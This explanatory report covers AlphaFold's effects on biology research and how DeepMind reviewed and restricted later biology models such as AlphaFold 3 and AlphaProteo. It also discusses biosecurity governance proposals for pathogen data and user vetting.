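By 2026 researchers had cited the AlphaFold 2 paper more than 48,000 times, according to Lytras and colleagues. Citations show that scientists use a tool, but they are weaker evidence that it changed what scientists discovered. Several groups of economists have tried to measure AlphaFold 2's effect on discoveries.

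In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compared how the number of basic research papers changed after July 2021 for proteins with and without a measured structure before AlphaFold's release. Of about 570,000 well-catalogued proteins, only 8% had one. They made this comparison because AlphaFold's predictions added little for those proteins but were often the first structures anyone had seen for the rest.

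The comparison removes trends that affect both groups. If papers on proteins with measured structures rose by 10% and papers on the others rose by 32%, for example, the relative increase would be 20%, since 1.32 divided by 1.10 is 1.20. Hill and Stein estimate the relative increase at 16 to 25%, and *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), NBER's summary of their paper, puts it above 35% by 2024. The AAUP-NC post quotes 23 to 32%, presumably from a different version of the paper. Papers on the previously unsolved proteins also cite the main AlphaFold publications about 50% more often, which supports the view that the predictions caused at least part of the shift.

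AlphaFold also helped with experiments. Crystallographers often need a rough starting model to interpret their X-ray data, and they used to take one from a similar protein whose structure was known. For proteins with no known similar structure, the use of starting models rose by 21 percentage points after the release, and by the end of the period more than half of these proteins' new structures used one from AlphaFold. The total number of new measured structures hardly changed.

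Researchers disagree about whether this work is opening up new areas of biology. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicted with high confidence. When that was the whole protein, new experimental structures rose by 41%, but the gain came from further work on proteins that already had an experimental structure. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and entirely new folds became less common. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, however, tracked 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out.

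The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Hill and Stein counted papers on a protein's function and its role in disease, which a biologist can write using only a predicted structure. Mohnen and Gans counted measured structures. Both could be right if biologists are studying more unfamiliar proteins without first measuring their shapes. The conflict between Mohnen and Gans and Sun and colleagues is harder to explain, because both used experimental structures. Mohnen and Gans's comparison of individual proteins gives better evidence of cause than a change in a field-wide trend, which other events of 2021 might have produced.

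AlphaFold's effect on individual productivity looks modest. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) linked AlphaFold 2 to a 2.5% rise in publication rates for researchers and 5.1% for laboratories, similar to the rises linked to other leading advances in the field. These are associations, and the scientists who adopted AlphaFold may already have been more productive.

Medical benefits are mostly still to come. Hill and Stein found no significant increase in early drug research on the newly visible proteins, although their data are noisy and omit experiments that companies keep private. Some individual cases are promising. For example, Griffin and colleagues describe how Matthew Higgins's team at Oxford used AlphaFold to help work out the first full-length structure of a malaria protein that is a leading vaccine target. The team could then see where antibodies that block transmission attach to it. Open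 release can therefore help people defend against disease, though it also creates a biosecurity risk.

DeepMind's premise about benefits is therefore well supported for basic science but so far unproven for medicine. But none of these studies compares open release with a free but managed service. Most of the gains that Hill and Stein measured could have come from the database alone, without the code and weights that let people predict new sequences. The virus collections are the clearest example of a benefit that required the open model, because their makers used it to predict structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins that DeepMind had left out.

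## Did later releases follow the same process?

DeepMind repeated the internal review and outside consultation for its next major biology release, AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, and made the review more formal. But it released AlphaFold 3 as a restricted website rather than openly, and it has placed limits on most of its later biology systems too.

In 2022, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote only that DeepMind was using "elements" of what it had learned in other releases, and that they hoped other developers would find its process useful. They also promised to seek more outside advice at every stage and to study AI for biology more broadly, rather than one project at a time. AlphaFold 3 is the best test of those promises because DeepMind published a separate document about its biosecurity review.

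### The review of AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind developed it with its sister company Isomorphic Labs. Isomorphic Labs said the model improved on existing methods by at least 50% for proteins' interactions with other types of molecule.

According to Griffin and colleagues, DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation team worked with the AlphaFold developers and outside experts to assess ethics and safety, including the likelihood and impact of possible benefits and harms. The Responsibility and Safety Council then reviewed the assessment and gave further feedback on the release. DeepMind also researched where AI biology tools were heading, which fulfils one of the 2022 promises. Griffin and colleagues report the assessment's conclusion but not the estimates behind it, so outsiders still cannot check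 the reasoning in detail.

DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts over the whole of AlphaFold's development, in fields from DNA synthesis and virology to national security. The total therefore probably includes the 30 or more from the first consultation, in which case the later rounds may have added only about 20 people.

DeepMind applied a different test to AlphaFold 3. In 2022 it had relied on the practical barriers that anyone trying to cause harm would still face in the remaining steps of an attack. In 2024 it instead compared AlphaFold 3 with other readily available, state-of-the-art structure prediction tools, and concluded that the new model caused no "material uplift in risk".

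The comparison with existing tools is easier, since reviewers can run two programs on the same problems. But it covers only the risk a new tool adds to theirs. The existing tools presumably included AlphaFold 2, so DeepMind's first release made its second easier to justify. Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose reviewers approve any tool that adds less than 10% to the existing risk. Five successive releases that each add 5% would all pass, and together they would raise the risk by about 28%.

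John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2 and was a senior author of the AlphaFold 3 paper, described the conclusion a little differently. He reportedly told the press that the benefits to science far outweighed the marginal biosecurity risks, according to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. By that standard, a system could add a substantial risk and still be acceptable if its benefits were large enough. DeepMind put Griffin and colleagues' stricter version in writing.

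### A website without code

DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 to scientists on 8 May 2024 as AlphaFold Server, a free website for non-commercial use. DeepMind first limited each user to ten predictions a day and later raised the limit to 20. At 20 a day, one person would need more than three years to work through the 23,391 human proteins in the original AlphaFold database. Users had to pick small molecules from a fixed list, which ruled out most candidate drugs. According to EMBL-EBI's training course, users also may not use the results to train machine learning models or put them into docking or screening tools, which are programs for finding molecules that bind to a protein.

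The server also blocked a small number of viral protein sequences. Griffin and colleagues present this as a trial of screening methods for future, more powerful models, rather than a safeguard AlphaFold 3 needed. They compare it to the checks that gene synthesis companies run on customers' DNA orders. They acknowledge that the field still had to agree on which sequences should cause concern.

The missing code caused a much bigger argument than the viral block. Ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, wrote a letter to *Nature*, which had published the AlphaFold 3 paper, and more than 1,000 people had signed it by the end of May. In the letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, they objected that nobody could test one of the paper's central claims, about new drug-like molecules, because the server did not accept them. *Nature* had published pseudocode, an outline of the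 algorithms, but the scientists expected it would take months to turn this into a working program.

One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He repeatedly asked for the code but did not get it. He told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake, and they did not show him the revised paper before it came out.

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal considers many factors when it decides whether authors must share code, including "the potential implications for biosecurity", as Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reported. A later *Nature* editorial argued that private companies fund most of the world's research and often do not publish it, so journals should work with them to bring more of it into peer review. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational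 biologist at Columbia University, answered that the journal was applying a double standard, because it expects academics to provide their code.

Soon after more than 500 people had signed in protest, the AlphaFold 3 team announced on X that it would release the model and its weights for academic use within six months. It released them on 11 November 2024. The timing suggests that the protest prompted the promise, or at least brought it forward. There is no sign that a new safety finding prompted it.

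The protesters and the biosecurity specialists were partly looking at the same facts. Wankowicz and colleagues praised AlphaFold 2's open code because other researchers had extended it to new uses, including protein design. They saw this as a reason to publish AlphaFold 3 the same way, but someone worried about the misuse of design tools could cite it as a reason for caution.

### Safety and commercial reasons for the limits

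DeepMind's own statements suggest that its reasons were mainly commercial. Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind vice president who co-wrote both the 2022 account and the biosecurity document, told *Nature* that the company had to balance scientific access against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) quotes the remark. ASBMB Today's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* noted that *Nature*'s editor had raised biosecurity and that DeepMind had never explicitly given it as the reason.

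The limits fit that explanation. They excluded companies, custom drug molecules and drug-screening software, all of which matter to Isomorphic's business, but allowed anyone with a non-commercial purpose to study nearly any natural protein, including most pathogen proteins. The ban on custom molecules might also have hindered someone studying how a poison binds to a human protein, but Griffin and colleagues do not give this as a reason. If AlphaFold 3 added no material risk, DeepMind had little safety reason to restrict it so tightly.

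There may also have been pressure inside the company. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reports that Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away had caused friction at Google, where it brought prestige but little direct revenue. The article does not date the friction, so it is only weak evidence about the 2024 decision.

The November release was still much more restricted than that of AlphaFold 2. Anyone could download the code, but its licence forbids commercial use. To get the weights, researchers have to fill in Google's *AlphaFold 3* request form. Google DeepMind grants access at its "sole discretion" and aims to answer within two to three business days. The terms limit the weights to universities, non-profits, government bodies and similar organisations.

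This form of managed access offers some protection, because DeepMind knows who received the weights and can refuse an applicant, but it gives up other protections. Griffin and colleagues had listed storage on Google's secure infrastructure as a safety measure, but approved users now keep their own copies elsewhere and can presumably also run the viral sequences that the server blocks.

Outside groups soon weakened the limits on commercial use too. On 28 October 2025, less than 18 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper, a consortium led by AlQuraishi launched OpenFold3, a reconstruction of AlphaFold 3 that companies may use (Science News, *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*). The consortium worked from AlphaFold 3's code, which DeepMind had published in November 2024 under a non-commercial licence.

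### Other biology systems

DeepMind released three other biology systems in different ways. In September 2023, eight months before AlphaFold 3, it introduced AlphaMissense, which rates how likely a change to a single amino acid in a human protein is to cause disease. DeepMind published the system's predictions and code but kept the trained weights, saying it wanted to prevent unsafe uses.

AlphaProteo, a biological design tool that DeepMind announced in September 2024, creates new proteins that attach to a chosen target. DeepMind published a technical report but not the code or weights, and invited selected scientists to apply as testers. It cited biosecurity risks and said outside experts were advising it on sharing the work in phases. This was roughly what DeepMind had promised in 2022 to do for future advances.

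AlphaGenome predicts how changes in DNA affect the activity of genes. DeepMind first offered it through an online service in June 2025 and later released the weights. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) restricts the weights to non-commercial use by non-commercial organisations, a kind of limit that does more to protect revenue than to stop misuse.

The Responsibility and Safety Council presumably reviewed all three releases, since its remit covers the company's research projects. DeepMind's announcements give much less detail about that review than Griffin and colleagues give about AlphaFold 3's. The strictest limits are on AlphaProteo, which designs proteins, as one would expect if the review took risk seriously. But AlphaProteo could also be valuable in drug discovery, so commercial interest could explain the limits too.

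Isomorphic Labs has moved furthest from open release. In February 2026 it announced IsoDDE, a drug design system that AlQuraishi called an advance "on the scale of an AlphaFold4". The company released a 27-page technical report with little detail on how the system works, and its president, Max Jaderberg, has no plans to reveal more. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* mentions drug-development deals potentially worth billions of pounds but gives no safety reason for the secrecy. IsoDDE is an Isomorphic product, not a DeepMind release, but it is the most direct successor to AlphaFold 3, and outside scientists cannot use it.

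### The 2026 programme and the end of the AlphaFold team

On 16 July 2026, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs set out a joint programme in *Our approach to bioresilience*. Its safety process has four steps. Staff work out who might misuse a model and how (threat modelling), test whether the model would help them (evaluations), add safeguards (mitigations), and watch how people use it (monitoring). Monitoring is the largest change from AlphaFold 2, which users run on their own computers. It is practical only while the developer hosts the model or can otherwise see how people use it.

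The companies describe this process for "models, like Gemini", Google's general-purpose AI, and do not say whether a specialised system like AlphaFold would go through all four steps. They also offer some models and agents to trusted partners for preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks. DeepMind classes these as "low-risk" restricted releases, according to Axios reporting cited in The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*.

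DeepMind now also names a condition under which it would refuse a release, which its 2022 account did not. Helen King, its vice president of responsibility, told Axios that if a model were reaching a "critical capability level" and the company lacked appropriate mitigations, "then we would not be launching". In DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the term means a level at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. King said no model had reached that level. The condition is clearer than a general balance of benefits and harms, but DeepMind still judges for itself whether a model has met it.

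Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. The company confirmed that staff had moved to other work, and a spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. Jumper had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic, a rival AI company. Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind employees who wrote the original AlphaFold paper have left the company, according to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times report. The database and the server are still running.

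The break-up probably has little direct effect on who reviews releases. The AlphaFold team built the system and supplied technical knowledge, while a separate team managed the assessment and the council reviewed it. Neither news report describes a change to the assessment team or the council. But DeepMind has lost some of the people who best understood what AlphaFold could do, which could matter if someone reports a new misuse or asks DeepMind to reconsider the limits on AlphaFold 3.

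The change of strategy behind the break-up may matter more. Kohli said DeepMind used to organise each project around a single scientific challenge and now concentrates on Gemini-based systems that help scientists and automate parts of their research. Reviewers could give a fairly complete description of what AlphaFold 2 did because it did only one thing. A general research assistant might help with thousands of biological tasks, so reviewers have to choose which to test.

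### Influence outside DeepMind

AlphaFold 2's open release influenced what scientists expect. In a letter endorsed by over 1,000 people, Wankowicz and colleagues wrote that AlphaFold 3 had failed to meet the standard it set. OpenFold, a rebuilt version of AlphaFold 2, and its successor OpenFold3 are direct copies of DeepMind's systems. But Wankowicz and colleagues wanted the code and the ability to test it, and did not ask other developers to set up a review committee or consult biosecurity experts.

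Evidence that other developers copied the review itself is harder to find, and similar behaviour alone would not show that they did. Two prominent models' developers took precautions at a different stage, by leaving data out of training. ESM3's developers excluded viral proteins from the training data for their protein language model, which generated the new fluorescent protein. Evo 2's developers trained their model on DNA but excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. DeepMind reviewed finished systems and then restricted them, so these precautions do not show that either group followed its example.

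*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving out the data made ESM3 noticeably worse on virus benchmarks and Evo 2 poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. But some of the same researchers then trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human-infecting viruses, and it became better at predicting other such sequences and which variants of SARS-CoV-2 would escape the immune system. Excluding data is therefore a partial safeguard for an openly released model, because others can later train the model on that data.

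For this reason Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the most dangerous new data before developers can train on it. They sort pathogen data into five levels. The lowest, which covers the vast majority of biological data, has no restrictions. The next includes measured or predicted structures of proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes. Many of the viral predictions that EMBL-EBI added to the AlphaFold database in 2026 are of this type. The proposal applies to newly created data, so it would not require anyone to withdraw existing collections, but similar future collections might face limits.

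*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes three tiers of checks on users, based on banks' know-your-customer rules, instead of blocking particular requests or outputs. It argues that blocking suits biology badly because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do, and a novel threat may not match anything on a list. This is a serious objection to the kind of screening DeepMind tried on AlphaFold Server. DeepMind's request form for the AlphaFold 3 weights also collects information about users, but its published conditions mostly concern whether users are commercial.

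Feldman and colleagues drew on anti-money-laundering rules, and Bloomfield and colleagues drew on methods for protecting private data, such as secure research environments for health records. Neither group names the AlphaFold release as its model. Both want routine access controls that would apply across many developers, whereas DeepMind was judging its own product.

In *Scientific slop*, Greenbaum (2026), a legal scholar and biologist, argues that AlphaFold did set a worrying pattern. Scientists adopted it because it gave useful answers, he writes, and "governance, if it arrives at all, arrives after the fact". He expects them to judge later AI systems in the same way, including ones that propose hypotheses or design experiments. Systems of that kind will be harder to check than AlphaFold, whose predictions researchers can compare with measured structures.

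The criticism is too broad if governance includes a developer's own review, since DeepMind consulted experts and a committee before releasing anything. It is stronger if governance means rules that outsiders can enforce. Greenbaum's article is a conceptual analysis and does not trace particular later decisions back to AlphaFold. Greenbaum notes that AlphaFold 3 complicates the pattern, because DeepMind restricted it first and opened it under pressure. Scientists had objected that the restrictions threatened reproducibility.
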